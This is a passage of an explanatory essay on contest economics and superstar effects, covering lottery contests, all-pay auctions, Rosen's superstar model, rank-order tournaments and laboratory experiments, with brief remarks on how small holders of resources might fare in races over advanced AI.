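# Superstar economics and rank-order payoffs: when small holders get nothing

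## What is the difference between being paid by share and being paid by rank?

In economics, a contest is a competition in which parties spend money, time or effort to win a prize, and each party's spending lowers the others' chances. Economists have applied the idea to advertising, lobbying, lawsuits, patent races, election campaigns, wars and sport (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2013, *Contest functions*). The survey *The theory of contests* divides a contest into parts, including the prize, the cost of each action a contestant can take, and a function that links everyone's actions to who gets the prize. That function matters greatly to a contestant with little to spend, because a tenth of the resources brings a tenth of the prize under some versions and nothing under others.

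Suppose a firm has 1% of all the resources in a contest for a prize of 100 million dollars. A firm, person, group or state in that position is a small holder. If the contestants split the prize in proportion to what each put in, the small holder collects one million dollars. This is a share-proportional outcome, and economists call the arrangement a proportional-prize contest. Profit sharing inside a company works roughly this way. In a lottery contest, one contestant wins everything in a draw, and each contestant's chance equals its share of the resources. The small holder then has a 1% chance of 100 million dollars and a 99% chance of nothing. If the largest contestant always takes the prize, the small holder gets nothing, and it would still get nothing with 40% of the resources if a rival had 41%. Economists call this an all-pay auction, because the highest bid wins for certain and the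 losers pay their bids too.

People call both the lottery and the all-pay auction "winner-take-all" because each has a single winner, but a small contestant can have a 1% chance in the lottery and no chance in the auction. The all-pay auction is an extreme case of a rank-order payoff, which is a reward that depends on a contestant's place, regardless of how much it spent or how narrowly it won. Milder rank-order payoffs also reward second and third place.

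Some arguments about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) assume that a group's share of resources becomes its share of influence over the future. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) assumes this when it says that people who hold 99% of the world's resources can expect about 99% of the long-run influence if they can copy whatever works for a rival AI. Other writers expect a race with one winner. *Liberalism Forever* (2026), an essay on managing the far future, cites the view that such short-term races may permanently decide who controls the far future.

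### One formula for the three rules

Economists call the function that turns everyone's resources into chances of winning a contest success function. Its most common version goes back to work that Gordon Tullock published in 1980 on rent-seeking, which means spending to capture a favour or a privilege without producing anything new:

p_i = x_i^r / (x_1^r + x_2^r + ... + x_n^r)

Here x_i is what contestant i puts in, n is the number of contestants, and p_i is contestant i's chance of winning. The exponent r is the decisiveness of the contest, which sets how strongly an advantage in resources raises the chance of winning. If one contestant has twice the resources of another, the richer one is 2^r times as likely to win. That is twice as likely at r = 1, four times at r = 2, and only about 1.4 times at r = 0.5. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025), which uses the formula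 for fights over resources, calls a contest "rich-rewarding" when r is above 1 and "poor-rewarding" when r is below 1.

Jia and colleagues describe the exponent r as a measure of noise. When r is close to zero, spending makes almost no difference, so a contestant who spends 1 unit and one who spends 99 have nearly even chances. As r grows without limit, the noise disappears and the contest becomes an all-pay auction. The lottery contest is the intermediate case where r = 1.

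The formula assumes that only the ratio of resources matters, so one dollar against 99 gives the same odds as one billion against 99 billion. Economists also use functions in which the difference matters instead. Under those, armies of 1,000 and 1,098 soldiers would be as badly matched as armies of 1 and 99. That seems wrong for most purposes, though the difference is sometimes the better measure. Other versions allow a draw in which nobody wins. The ratio form is the usual choice, and the percentages that follow depend on it.

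### One large rival or many small ones

If the small holder has 1 unit and a single rival has 99, the small holder's chance of winning at r = 1 is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%, which is exactly its share. At r = 0.5, the rival's 99 units count as their square root, about 9.95, and the small holder's chance rises to about 9.1%. At r = 2, the 99 units count as 9,801, and the chance falls to about 0.01%. As r grows without limit, the chance approaches zero.

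If 99 separate contestants with 1 unit each replace the single rival, the small holder still has 1% of the total. But 1 raised to any power is 1, so the formula gives 1/(1 + 99), or 1%, at every value of r. Even in an all-pay auction, the hundred contestants tie, and the usual tie-breaking rule gives each an equal chance. In the cases in between, the result depends on both the size of the rivals and the decisiveness of the contest.

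| Who holds the other 99 units | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 | r without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rival with 99 | 9.1% | 1% | 0.01% | 0 |
| Nine rivals with 11 each | 3.2% | 1% | 0.09% | 0 |
| 33 rivals with 3 each | 1.7% | 1% | 0.34% | 0 |
| 99 rivals with 1 each | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

*A small holder's chance of winning with 1 unit out of 100, calculated from the ratio form.*

A small holder loses out on average only when r is above 1 and at least one rival is larger than it is. How much larger the rival must be to cause a serious loss depends on r. Suppose that two of the 99 equal rivals merge. At r = 2, the merged pair has a 3.9% chance of winning, up from a combined 2% before the merger, while the small holder's chance falls only from 1% to 0.98%. In an all-pay auction, the same merger leaves the small holder with nothing. The example also suggests that equal contestants may not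 stay equal, because they gain by combining whenever r is above 1.

The outcome therefore depends heavily on the value of r, and knowing what a contest is about is not enough to determine r. Economists have modelled both patent races and lobbying as lottery contests and as all-pay auctions. Against one large rival, a laboratory with 1% of the research money would have a 1% chance of winning in a lottery contest and no chance in an all-pay auction.

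In the formula, x is the amount a contestant commits, which may be far less than it holds. Hirshleifer (1991) argued in *The Paradox of Power* that poorer contenders have good reason to commit a larger part of what they own, and that they often gain on richer ones by doing so. In his account, the richer side gains ground only when the conflict is decisive enough. In the example with one rival at r = 2, the small holder's chance rises from 0.01% to about 1% if the rival commits only a tenth of its 99 units.

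*Capital in the 22nd Century* makes a similar distinction between holding and committing. Trammell argues that once AI makes capital a true substitute for labour, nearly everything will eventually belong to those who are wealthiest at the transition, or to their heirs, and specifically to those among them who save most and invest for the highest long-run return. A large initial share will not stay large if its owner spends it on other things.

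### What a holder gets on average and what it ends up with

The quantity p_i can be read as either the chance of winning the whole prize or a share of it. At r = 1, the first reading gives the lottery contest and the second gives the proportional-prize contest. In both, a small holder with 1% of the resources gets 1% of the prize on average. Both readings also work at other values of r. At r = 2, against the single large rival, the small holder could have a 0.01% chance of winning the whole prize or receive a guaranteed 0.01% of it.

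For given resources, the exponent determines a holder's average share of the prize. Whether contestants can divide the prize determines how far the share a holder actually receives can differ from that average. Having a single winner can leave most entrants with nothing, but it does not by itself lower small holders' average share.

*Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests* (Cason, Masters and Sheremeta, 2020) compared the two arrangements in a laboratory at Purdue University. In each round, 144 students competed in random pairs for a prize of 100 units of experimental money. Each student chose an effort between 0 and 100, at a cost that rose with the square of the effort, and a computer multiplied the effort by a random number to add some luck. In some rounds the computer drew one winner, with better odds for greater effort. In others it split the prize according to performance.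 In theory, students should choose the same effort under both rules and, in the version with less luck, earn the same average payoff of 38 units a round.

The students earned less than that, averaging 19.7 units in the lottery and 27.1 with the shared prize, because they spent more than the theory recommends under both rules, and most of all when one winner took everything. The two rules pay the same on average when spending is the same, but people may spend differently when the whole prize is at stake. The rules differed far more in the spread of payoffs than in the average. The standard deviation was 49.7 units in the lottery and 16.5 with the shared prize. The spread is better evidence of the difference than the median payoff, which was 0 in the lottery and 27.6 with the shared prize. The lottery's design nearly guaranteed a median of zero, because half of the students lost each round,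 no loser could finish above zero, and no winner could finish below it.

Those students started as equals, with roughly even odds, while a 1% holder faces much longer odds. In a lottery for a prize of 100, it wins 1 on average, with a standard deviation of almost 10. Repeating the lottery evens out luck, but slowly, and after a hundred independent lotteries a 1% holder still has about a 37% chance of never having won. Losers must also have resources left to enter again. In *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation*, the winner ends up with the resources of both contenders, so the loser has nothing left to enter a second draw.

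How a holder values the prize determines whether it should mind the difference between its average share and the share it actually receives. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes a case in which the United States and China each have an even chance of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1, so each side expects about 5,000 units on average, the same as it would get from a deal to split the total evenly. But suppose each side values every tenfold increase equally, so that going from 1 unit to 10 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The gamble is then worth only as much as a guaranteed 100 units, a fiftieth of what the deal offers.

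The factor of fifty comes entirely from that assumption about value. A holder that valued every unit equally would be almost indifferent between the gamble and the deal, because only the average would matter to it. The assumption is probably closer to how most people and most states behave when their own survival or livelihood is at stake, so a claim that small holders keep their share "in expectation" should reassure them less than it seems to.

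### Resources and what they buy

The formula so far treats resources as if they entered the contest directly, but buyers and judges respond to things like a product or a performance, whose quality depends only partly on resources. Jia and colleagues give the example of sports teams, whose effective strength on the day depends on how well the coaches develop the players and combine their efforts, as well as on money. In Cason and colleagues' model, performance equals effort multiplied by a factor that can represent luck or unknown ability.

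Ability can change the result. If the small holder's single unit goes 50 times as far as each of its rival's 99 units, then at r = 1 the small holder has 50 chances in 149, about one in three, despite holding 1% of the resources. In an all-pay auction decided by performance it still gets nothing, because 50 is less than 99. If its unit goes 100 times as far, it wins the entire prize in the same auction. High decisiveness favours whoever leads in what the contest measures, who may not be the contestant with the most money. How closely money and performance go together is an empirical question, and the answer may differ a great deal between a music market, where talent is hard to buy, and a contest whose main input is computing power, which anyone with enough money can rent.

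## Why can the best seller earn far more than the second best?

A famous singer can earn many times as much as one whom most listeners would consider almost as good. Economists call this the superstar effect, in which small differences in quality produce large differences in earnings and market size. Sherwin Rosen gave the standard explanation in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981). In his model, the gap in earnings arises because buyers choose whom to buy from and sellers choose how many buyers to serve. Nobody announces a prize, as happens in the workplace tournaments that he and Edward Lazear analysed the same year.

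### How Rosen's model works

Buyers in the model care about quality multiplied by quantity, so two concerts of quality 6 are worth as much to them as one concert of quality 12. Each purchase also has a fixed cost, s, on top of the ticket price. For a concert, s might be the value of the evening it takes up, and two concerts take up two evenings. A buyer who pays a price p for quality z spends p + s altogether, which is (p + s)/z for each unit of quality. Sellers of different quality can all find buyers only if this cost per unit is the same for every seller. If v stands for that common cost, the price of each quality has to be

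p(z) = vz − s

Suppose v is 1 and s is 10. Quality 11 then sells for 1 and quality 12 sells for 2, so a concert that is 9% better sells for twice the price. Buyers don't mind which they choose because, including the 10 for the evening, quality 11 costs them 11 and quality 12 costs them 12. Quality 10 sells for nothing because the evening alone costs as much as the concert is worth, and a worse performer would have to pay people to come.

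A lesser performer is a poor substitute for a better one because of the fixed cost, s. If s were zero, price would be proportional to quality, and the better concert would cost only 9% more. In Rosen's words, hearing several mediocre singers "does not add up to a single outstanding performance" (quoted in Clement, 2002, *Perfectly Competitive Superstars*).

Better sellers also sell more, helped by joint consumption, which means that a seller can serve more buyers with little or no extra effort or expense. A singer puts the same effort into a song whether ten people hear it or ten thousand. *Stardom and Talent* (Adler, 2005) describes how, before recording, even the best singer could reach only a limited number of people, so singers at every level of talent found audiences. Once people could buy cheap recordings, everyone could listen to the best singers.

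Suppose that serving m buyers costs a seller m²/200, so that one more buyer costs about m/100. Each seller expands until serving one more buyer would cost as much as the ticket price. The seller of quality 11 serves 100 buyers at a price of 1, for revenue of 100. The seller of quality 12 serves 200 at a price of 2, for revenue of 400, and the seller of quality 13 serves 300 at a price of 3, for revenue of 900.

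Earnings in this example are convex in talent, meaning that each extra unit of talent adds more to earnings than the one before. An extra unit of quality lets a seller charge every buyer v more, and better sellers have more buyers. *A Competitive Model of (Super)Stars* (Perri, 2005) finds that revenue stays convex even when better quality costs more to supply, as long as costs rise less than in proportion to quality.

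Now suppose a new technology cuts the cost of serving m buyers by 90%, to m²/2,000. All the sellers want to expand, so more quality comes onto the market and v falls. How far it falls depends on how much more people want to buy. The table shows the outcome if v falls to 10/11, or about 0.91.

| Quality | Price before | Buyers before | Revenue before | Price after | Buyers after | Revenue after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
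| 11 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 2 | 200 | 400 | 0.91 | 909 | 826 |
| 13 | 3 | 300 | 900 | 1.82 | 1,818 | 3,306 |

*An illustration of Rosen's model with s = 10, before and after a tenfold fall in the cost of serving buyers.*

The seller of quality 11 is as good as before but loses all its income, because the lowest quality anyone will pay for has risen from 10 to 11. The best seller's share of revenue rises from 64% to 80%.

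These figures assume that buyers want much more quality once it is cheaper. If they want only the same total amount as before, the seller of quality 13 takes the entire market, but its revenue drops from 900 to about 324. Lowering the cost of reaching buyers concentrates the market in both cases, but the star earns more only if demand grows enough. Weaker sellers may also earn more for a while. In a model by Michele Boldrin and David Levine that Clement describes, cheaper copying at first raises all performers' earnings at the same rate, and only later crowds out the least able.

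### What limits concentration

Crowding is one limit on the size of a seller's audience. Rosen remarked that people would rather hear a concert in a hall of moderate size than in Yankee Stadium. A larger audience makes the concert worse for each listener, so a popular band has to play more often to reach more people, and each performance takes time and effort. Capacity limits other sellers more strictly, since even the best surgeon can operate on only so many patients in a week.

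The formula also assumes that all buyers agree about quality, but tastes differ. A singer whom most listeners rank second may be the favourite of a tenth of the audience, and can make a living from those fans.

A seller may also choose not to serve everyone. Adler points out that an artist who is far better than the rest is like a monopolist. Such an artist may earn more by charging a small audience a high price than by charging a large audience a low one. Weaker rivals can then serve the remaining buyers.

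Live music complicates Rosen's account because top acts earn a disproportionate share of concert revenue even though reaching another listener at a concert is costly. Perri explains this by arguing that buyers consider a few acts much better than the others. In his model, no seller needs more than a small part of the market, and buyers can freely substitute quantity for quality. The stars still take an outsized share of revenue, but only if their quality is well above everyone else's. A large gap in earnings is therefore poor evidence of a small gap in quality.

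### What television did to entertainers' incomes

Rosen's theory is hard to test by comparing talent with income, because nobody has a reliable scale for talent. Koenig (2021), in *Technical Change and Superstar Effects*, instead examined how incomes changed when entertainers could suddenly reach more people. Successful American entertainers in the 1940s typically performed to live audiences of a few hundred. The first television stations had to film live and close to their antennas, so a new station gave a much larger audience mainly to local entertainers. The government ranked places for stations by fixed characteristics such as population, so stations are unlikely to have simply gone where entertainers' incomes were about to rise.

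Koenig used census data from 1940 to 1970 on actors, athletes, dancers, musicians and other entertainers in 722 local labour markets. A local television station roughly doubled the share of entertainers who earned enough to be in the top 1% of all American earners, from about 4% to about 8%. The number between the 95th and 99th percentiles grew by about half, though that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. The share with incomes between the 25th and 90th percentiles fell, and the share with low incomes rose.

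Total employment of entertainers fell by about 13% in areas that could receive a television signal, including areas with no station of their own. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range of roughly 1% to 25%. A decline fits the theory, since people who could watch a star at home had less reason to pay for a local act.

Two historical accidents make it more credible that television caused the changes in entertainers' top incomes. In 1948 the regulator discovered an error in its model of signal interference and stopped issuing licences for four years. Koenig found no rise in top incomes among entertainers in the places that narrowly missed getting a station. After the videotape recorder was introduced in 1956, stations no longer needed to film locally, and by 1970 the areas with early stations had lost their advantage. Korla Pandit, an organist with a popular show on a Los Angeles station,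 failed to become famous nationally, and by the 1960s he was reportedly teaching piano and playing at mall openings.

Television mostly benefited people who already earned more than others. Koenig traced the stars of 1950 back to the 1940 census and found that roughly 60% had been in the top tenth of earners, while fewer than 5% had been in the bottom tenth. He had no measure of how much better they were than the entertainers who lost work, so the study supports Rosen's prediction about wider reach but doesn't show whether small differences in talent were enough to produce large differences in pay.

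In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Testing the "superstar hypothesis"* (2023), Koenig said that superstar effects do not arise in industries where two mediocre people can achieve as much as one very good one. But in his view, watching two mediocre comedians is much less rewarding than watching one good show.

### When the two best sellers compete on price

In the worked example, each seller takes the market price as given, and each additional buyer costs more to serve than the last. The outcome changes if two sellers can each serve everyone at almost no cost and can undercut each other. Borghans and Groot (1998) analysed this case in *Superstardom and Monopolistic Power*, and Adler reduces their example to two artists and two buyers.

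Two buyers each value artist A's work at $1 and artist B's work at $2. If neither artist can make copies, A sells to one buyer for $1 and B sells to the other for $2. If copying is free, B can sell to both buyers, but competition from A limits B's price to $1, the difference in value between their works. If B charged $1.50, for example, each buyer would gain 50 cents by buying from B. A could then take both customers by charging 25 cents, which would leave each buyer with a gain of 75 cents. At $1, B sells to both buyers and earns $2, the same as without copying, while A earns nothing.

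B's income stays the same only because of the numbers in the example, but the limit on the price applies generally. If a product is worth $100 to each buyer and the next best is worth $99, the better seller can charge about $1. With a million buyers, it sells to all of them and collects $1 million, while the buyers keep $99 million in value. If two sellers are equally good, the one that serves the market can charge only enough to cover its costs. Adler concludes that under Rosen's theory, a star can be both hugely popular and hugely rich only if the star's talent exceeds everyone else's by just the right amount.

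A seller can therefore take all the sales without taking all the value. In the two-artist example, copying raises the total value of what people consume from $3 to $4. Each buyer used to pay the full value of the purchase and now gets something worth $2 for $1. If A were also one of the buyers, A would lose $1 of income as a producer and gain $1 as a consumer. A small holder that cannot sell anything may still be able to buy the best product cheaply, but it will need other income to pay for it.

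Buyers keep this advantage only while the weaker seller remains a threat. A rival that sells nothing but still pays for a studio or staff will eventually close, and the leader can then raise its price towards the full $100. If a new rival could quickly enter with a product worth $99, the leader would still have to keep its price low. The same reasoning may apply to AI models, which cost far more to develop than to offer to one more user.

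### Stars who are no better than their rivals

Borghans and Groot conclude that talent and cheap copying alone cannot explain why stars earn so much. They suggest that people like to watch whoever they know to be the best, and stay with that performer even when a rival's lower price fully makes up for the difference in talent. Adler objects that buyers have no reason to stay if the lower price fully compensates them. He thinks the argument works only if "the best" is replaced with "the most popular".

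In Adler's 1985 theory, many artists have enough talent to be stars. People enjoy an artist more as they learn more about the artist's work, and economists call this knowledge consumption capital. People build it up by listening, reading about the artist and talking with friends who know the same work. Popular artists are easier to read about and discuss, so people prefer artists whom others already follow.

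A star's lead can begin with luck. People choose at random among equally talented newcomers, and one happens to get a few more followers. Others switch to that artist because of the larger following, and the lead grows. An equally talented rival cannot win the audience back with a slightly lower price, because fans who left the star would have fewer people to talk with about the music. The star can therefore charge for popularity as well as for any gap in quality. Listeners may then conclude that the rival is worse, when they only know less about the rival's work.

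If the early choices are random, a hundred equally talented artists each have a 1% chance of becoming the star, as in a lottery contest with equal entries. But artists can try to improve their odds. Adler mentions writers who buy copies of their own books to get them onto the bestseller list, and musicians who pay disc jockeys to play their records. Borghans and Groot argued that such spending would use up the star's income. Adler replies that no artist would spend more than the chance of stardom is worth. With a hundred artists and a prize of $1 million, that limit is $10,000 each. If they all spent that much, the winner would still keep $990,000 and the other 99 would together lose $990,000, so the artists as a group would gain nothing.

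In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested how much a visible lead matters. On their website, 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how many times earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers split this second group among eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting from zero, so they could watch the same market develop eight times.

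Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among the visitors who chose without seeing the counts, and the most popular songs differed from one world to another. In a second experiment, the researchers listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them at random across a grid, and the results became more unequal and less predictable. Quality, measured by a song's popularity among people who could not see the counts, still mattered. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

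In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts (2008) reversed the popularity figures so that unpopular songs appeared to be hits. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but this did not hold for the market as a whole.

These experiments fit Adler's idea that a chance lead can grow, but they do not confirm his reason for it. The participants could not discuss the songs, so they may have used the counts as a hint about quality or as a way to decide what to try first. The songs were also free, so the experiments do not show how much a lower price would have helped an unpopular one. The results weaken the claim that a wide gap in success must reflect a gap in quality. Salganik and colleagues call Rosen's explanation of inequality incomplete, because some of the convexity in their results came from people following one another.

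### How firm size magnifies small differences

Talent can also have a wide reach without copying. A chief executive (CEO) can run only one company, but a good decision at a large company affects more money than the same decision at a small one. In the model in Gabaix and Landier's *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (2008), an executive's talent raises a company's value by a certain percentage, which is worth more to a larger company. Companies compete to hire the best, so the largest outbids the others for the most talented executive, the second largest hires the next, and so on down the ranking.

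They then asked how large the differences in talent would have to be to explain actual pay. Suppose the 250th largest American company could replace its chief executive, ranked 250th in talent, with the top-ranked one for a year at no extra salary. They estimated that the company's value would rise by only 0.016%, or about $4 million for a company worth $25 billion, the figure they used. Yet the top-ranked executive earns about 530% more than the 250th, a difference of around $44 million given typical pay of $8.34 million at that rank. The 250th company has no reason to pay an extra $44 million for a $4 million gain, but a much larger company can justify the extra pay because the same percentage gain is worth more to it.

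According to the same formula, the second-ranked executive earns about 79% as much as the first, because the best executive cannot take both jobs. But when two artists can make unlimited free copies of their work, the weaker one earns nothing, even though the gap in talent may be just as small. In his lecture slides *Superstars and Mediocrities*, Autor (2026) adds that pay in such models depends only on the quality of the people lower in the ranking. A company will pay extra for an executive only to the extent that the next one down would do the job less well.

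Gabaix and Landier had no direct measure of talent, so they inferred it from pay and company size. If companies compete freely for executives, a 0.016% difference in talent would justify the difference in pay, but the estimate is not evidence of such competition. They also note that the figure refers to talent as the market perceives it, and that the true differences are surely larger.

The evidence on pay over time is mixed. The pay of American chief executives and the value of large companies both rose about sixfold between 1980 and 2003. *CEO Pay and Firm Size*, a later study by Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat, found that company values fell by 17% between 2007 and 2009 while pay fell by 28%, and that both recovered by around a fifth in the next two years. But the simple model cannot explain why executive pay hardly changed between 1936 and 1970, and Japanese pay did not keep up with the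 sharp rise in the value of Japanese companies in the 1980s.

Another possibility is that some boards overpay. In Gabaix and Landier's model, if a tenth of companies decide to pay twice as much as others of their size, competition doubles the pay of every chief executive. A few careless boards could therefore set off a large rise in pay without any change in talent.

### Where quality comes from

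The superstar models explain how a ranking by quality turns into earnings, but not how resources improve quality. In Rosen's model and in Gabaix and Landier's, talent is fixed, and there is no budget for improving it. Adler's artists can pay for publicity, but he does not work out how much popularity a given budget buys.

How resources translate into quality can matter as much to a small holder as the shape of the market. Suppose a rival has 99 times the small holder's resources but can make a product only 9% better, with quality 12 against 11. With the original costs in the Rosen example, the small holder would collect 100 of the 500 in total revenue, or 20%, despite having 1% of the resources. It would collect nothing if both sellers could serve everyone at no cost and competed on price.

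## What does a rank-order prize do to a weaker contestant?

An employer who promises a promotion to the better of two managers is running a tournament. In *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (1981), Lazear and Rosen worked out how hard people try when their pay depends only on who did better.

The basic model has two equally able workers, and each one's output is effort plus luck. The employer fixes two payments beforehand, W1 for the worker with the higher output and W2 for the other. Effort e costs the worker C(e), and each extra unit of effort costs more than the last.

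An extra unit of effort brings a reward only when it turns a loss into a win, so it matters only in close contests. How often contests are close depends on luck. Let g(0) stand for the probability density, at zero, of the difference between the two workers' luck. When both workers make the same effort, one more unit from either raises that worker's chance of winning by about g(0). Each works harder until another unit would cost as much as it brings in:

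C'(e) = (W1 − W2) g(0)

Here C'(e) is the cost of one more unit of effort. Suppose the winner earns $1,000 more than the loser, and each worker's luck follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 units of output. Then g(0) is about 0.028, so an extra unit of effort raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 52.8%, which is worth about $28. If the standard deviation of luck doubles to 20, that unit is worth only $14, because extra effort now changes the result of fewer contests. The employer can restore the incentive by doubling the gap between the prizes to $2,000. Adding $500 to both prizes would make more people want to enter without making anyone work harder.

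### Why an employer would pay by rank

Lazear and Rosen found that when workers are equally able and care only about their average pay, a well-designed tournament produces the same effort and average pay as a fixed rate per unit of output. The winner gets the value of an average worker's output plus some amount, and the loser gets that value minus the same amount.

An employer might still prefer a tournament because ranking people can be cheaper than measuring what each one produces. A board may be able to tell which of its vice-presidents is best without knowing how much any of them adds to profits. Ranking also removes the effect of luck that everyone shares. A recession or a harsh supervisor can make all the workers look bad without changing their order.

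Tournaments could also explain why a vice-president's salary may triple on the day of promotion to president, even though the person's skills have not tripled. In Lazear and Rosen's account, the president's salary is a prize that gives all the junior managers a reason to work.

The drawback of a rank-order prize is risk. In one numerical example, a worker with 100 units of other income prefers the tournament, while a worker with 25 units prefers to be paid by output, although both have the same tastes and face the same amount of luck. The result depends on the assumed attitude to risk, but it suggests one reason people with little to fall back on might avoid a contest that richer people would enter.

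### When one worker is better than the other

A gap in ability weakens the incentive for both workers. In the $1,000 example, if one worker is expected to produce 28 units more than the other, an extra unit of effort from either is worth about $4 instead of $28. The extra unit would change the result only if the weaker worker is luckier by almost exactly 28 units, which is rare. Economists call the weaker worker's loss of effort the discouragement effect. The stronger worker can relax for the same reason.

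Lazear and Rosen considered handicaps as a remedy. If everyone knows who is better, competition between employers leads to a handicap equal to half the expected gap in output, so the stronger worker remains the favourite. An employer could instead pay the weaker worker more for winning and more for losing, which would compensate for the poor odds without changing the gap between the prizes.

When workers know their own ability but employers don't, weaker workers try to enter tournaments meant for strong ones, because the prizes there are larger, including the loser's prize, W2. Lazear and Rosen suggest that this is why employers ask for credentials and past results before letting people compete. A weak contestant's decision to enter therefore depends heavily on W2. Entering is much less attractive when losers receive nothing for their effort, as in an all-pay auction.

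### When the highest bid always wins

A tournament without luck is an all-pay auction. *The all-pay auction with complete information* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1996) sets out the solution for unequal contestants, which Hillman and Riley had found earlier.

Suppose the prize is worth 100 to the stronger contestant and 20 to the weaker one. This is equivalent to a difference in ability where both value the prize at 100, but the weaker one needs five times as much effort for each unit of performance. Each chooses a bid without seeing the other's.

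Both contestants choose their bids at random, because a predictable bid can be exploited. If the weaker one always bid 5, the stronger one would bid slightly more, and the weaker one would pay 5 and win nothing. The weaker contestant will never bid more than 20, so the stronger one can guarantee itself a profit of almost 80 by bidding just over 20.

In equilibrium, the stronger contestant is equally likely to bid any amount between 0 and 20. A bid of x from the weaker contestant then wins with probability x/20, and its expected profit is

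20 × (x/20) − x = 0

The weaker contestant expects zero whatever it bids, so it is willing to bid at random or to stay out. The stronger contestant will also bid at random only if every bid earns it the same expected profit, which has to be the 80 that it can guarantee. A bid of x must therefore win with probability (80 + x)/100:

100 × (80 + x)/100 − x = 80

According to this formula, even a tiny bid from the stronger contestant wins 80% of the time, so the weaker contestant must bid nothing 80% of the time. In the other 20% of contests, it bids at random between 0 and 20, exactly as its rival does, and wins half of them, or 10% of all contests.

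The stronger contestant spends 10 on average and expects to win 90, for a profit of 80. The weaker one spends 2 on average and expects to win 2, so it breaks even. In a lottery contest with the same two values, the weaker contestant would always enter, win one time in six and expect a small profit of about 0.6.

Equally matched contestants also gain nothing on average. If both valued the prize at 20, each would win half the time and spend an average of 10. The stronger contestant's 80 comes entirely from its advantage over the next best. A third contestant who valued the prize at 10 would never bid. *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers* (Hillman and Riley, 1989) uses this result to explain why few groups compete for some valuable political favours and why they spend so little relative to what the favours are worth.

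A limit on spending can help the weaker contestant. Che and Gale's *Caps on Political Lobbying* shows that when the cap is below half of the weaker contestant's value, both bid the maximum and each wins half the time. With a cap of 8 in the example, the weaker contestant's expected profit rises from zero to 2, and the stronger one's falls from 80 to 42. Total spending rises from 12 to 16 because the weaker contestant no longer stays out. A cap of 12 would leave the odds at 90 to 10.

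### Contestants with nothing else to spend their money on

The weaker contestant in the auction wins occasionally because its rival wants to save money and sometimes bids low. Suppose instead that the two have fixed budgets of 100 and 20 and no other use for the money, roughly like election campaigns that have to spend their funds before polling day. The richer contestant then loses nothing by bidding all 100, so if there is only one prize, it wins every time. If there were many prizes, the poorer contestant could concentrate its money on a few of them.

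A small budget can be nearly as damaging when money does have other uses. Suppose both contestants value the prize at 100, but the small holder has only 1 unit to spend and its rival has plenty. If the richer side wins ties, the same method of calculation shows that the rival bids exactly 1 unit in 99% of contests. The small holder stays out 99% of the time and wins about one contest in 20,000. Valuing the prize highly does little to help it, because its rival can match its entire budget by spending 1 unit.

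A contestant loses much less by staying out if it can use its money elsewhere. A company that abandons a race it would probably lose can return the money to its shareholders or enter another market. A state fighting for its survival gains little from unused weapons, and its stronger opponent has little reason to economise. The fixed-budget version seems closer to contests over long-run influence, at least when the contestants care about nothing else as much.

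### Laboratory contests

Cason and colleagues tested a third rule in their experiment at Purdue University, besides the lottery contest and the shared prize. Under this rule, the student with the better performance won the whole prize of 100 for certain. Each student's effort was multiplied by a random number, which ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 in the sessions with less luck and from 0 to 2 in the sessions with more.

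| Rule | Luck | Predicted effort | Actual effort | Predicted payoff | Actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best performance wins | Less | 70.7 | 62.4 | 0.0 | 6.7 |
| Best performance wins | More | 50.0 | 51.2 | 25.0 | 20.8 |
| Lottery | Less | 34.6 | 51.3 | 38.0 | 19.7 |
| Lottery | More | 31.1 | 46.1 | 40.3 | 25.8 |
| Shared prize | Less | 34.6 | 45.2 | 38.0 | 27.1 |
| Shared prize | More | 31.1 | 42.4 | 40.3 | 28.9 |

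*Average effort and payoff per round in Cason and colleagues' experiment, with a prize of 100.*

Students worked hardest when the better performance was certain to win. They made less effort when luck played a larger part, as Lazear and Rosen's formula predicts, and this drop was also largest when the better performance was certain to win. Paired students would have averaged 50 units each if neither had made any effort, but they kept an average of only 6.7 when luck played a smaller part and the better performance was certain to win. Rank-order pay can leave contestants with much less even when nobody starts at a disadvantage.

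The students may have overspent in the lottery and with the shared prize partly because people like to win. Almost 60% of them made some costly effort in a separate contest whose prize was worth nothing, and those who tried hardest there also tended to try harder for money. Students who disliked risk made less effort under all three rules.

Overbidding is common in other laboratory contests too. It is consistent with the discouragement effect, because a contestant can overspend and still cut back against a stronger rival. Overbidding also does a weaker contestant little good once the rival adapts. In the auction with values of 100 and 20, suppose the weaker contestant always bids at random between 0 and 20. If the stronger one continues to bid as before, the weaker one wins half the time but only breaks even on average. Once the stronger one starts bidding just over 20, the weaker one never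 wins and loses an average of 10 a round.

Because the Purdue students started as equals, the experiment could not test whether strong rivals discourage weak ones. An earlier paper by the same three economists did examine unequal contestants. *Entry into winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests* (Cason, Masters and Sheremeta, 2010) compared a single prize for the winner with a prize of the same size divided according to achievement. The shared prize attracted more entrants and produced more total achievement, because differences in ability discouraged weaker contestants less, while stronger ones performed just as well under either rule.

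A later review by Cason and colleagues reports that other experiments have also found that weaker contestants reduce their effort in tournaments, all-pay auctions and lottery contests. The laboratory evidence for discouragement is fairly broad, though most of these contests last minutes and have small stakes.

### Did Tiger Woods make other golfers worse?

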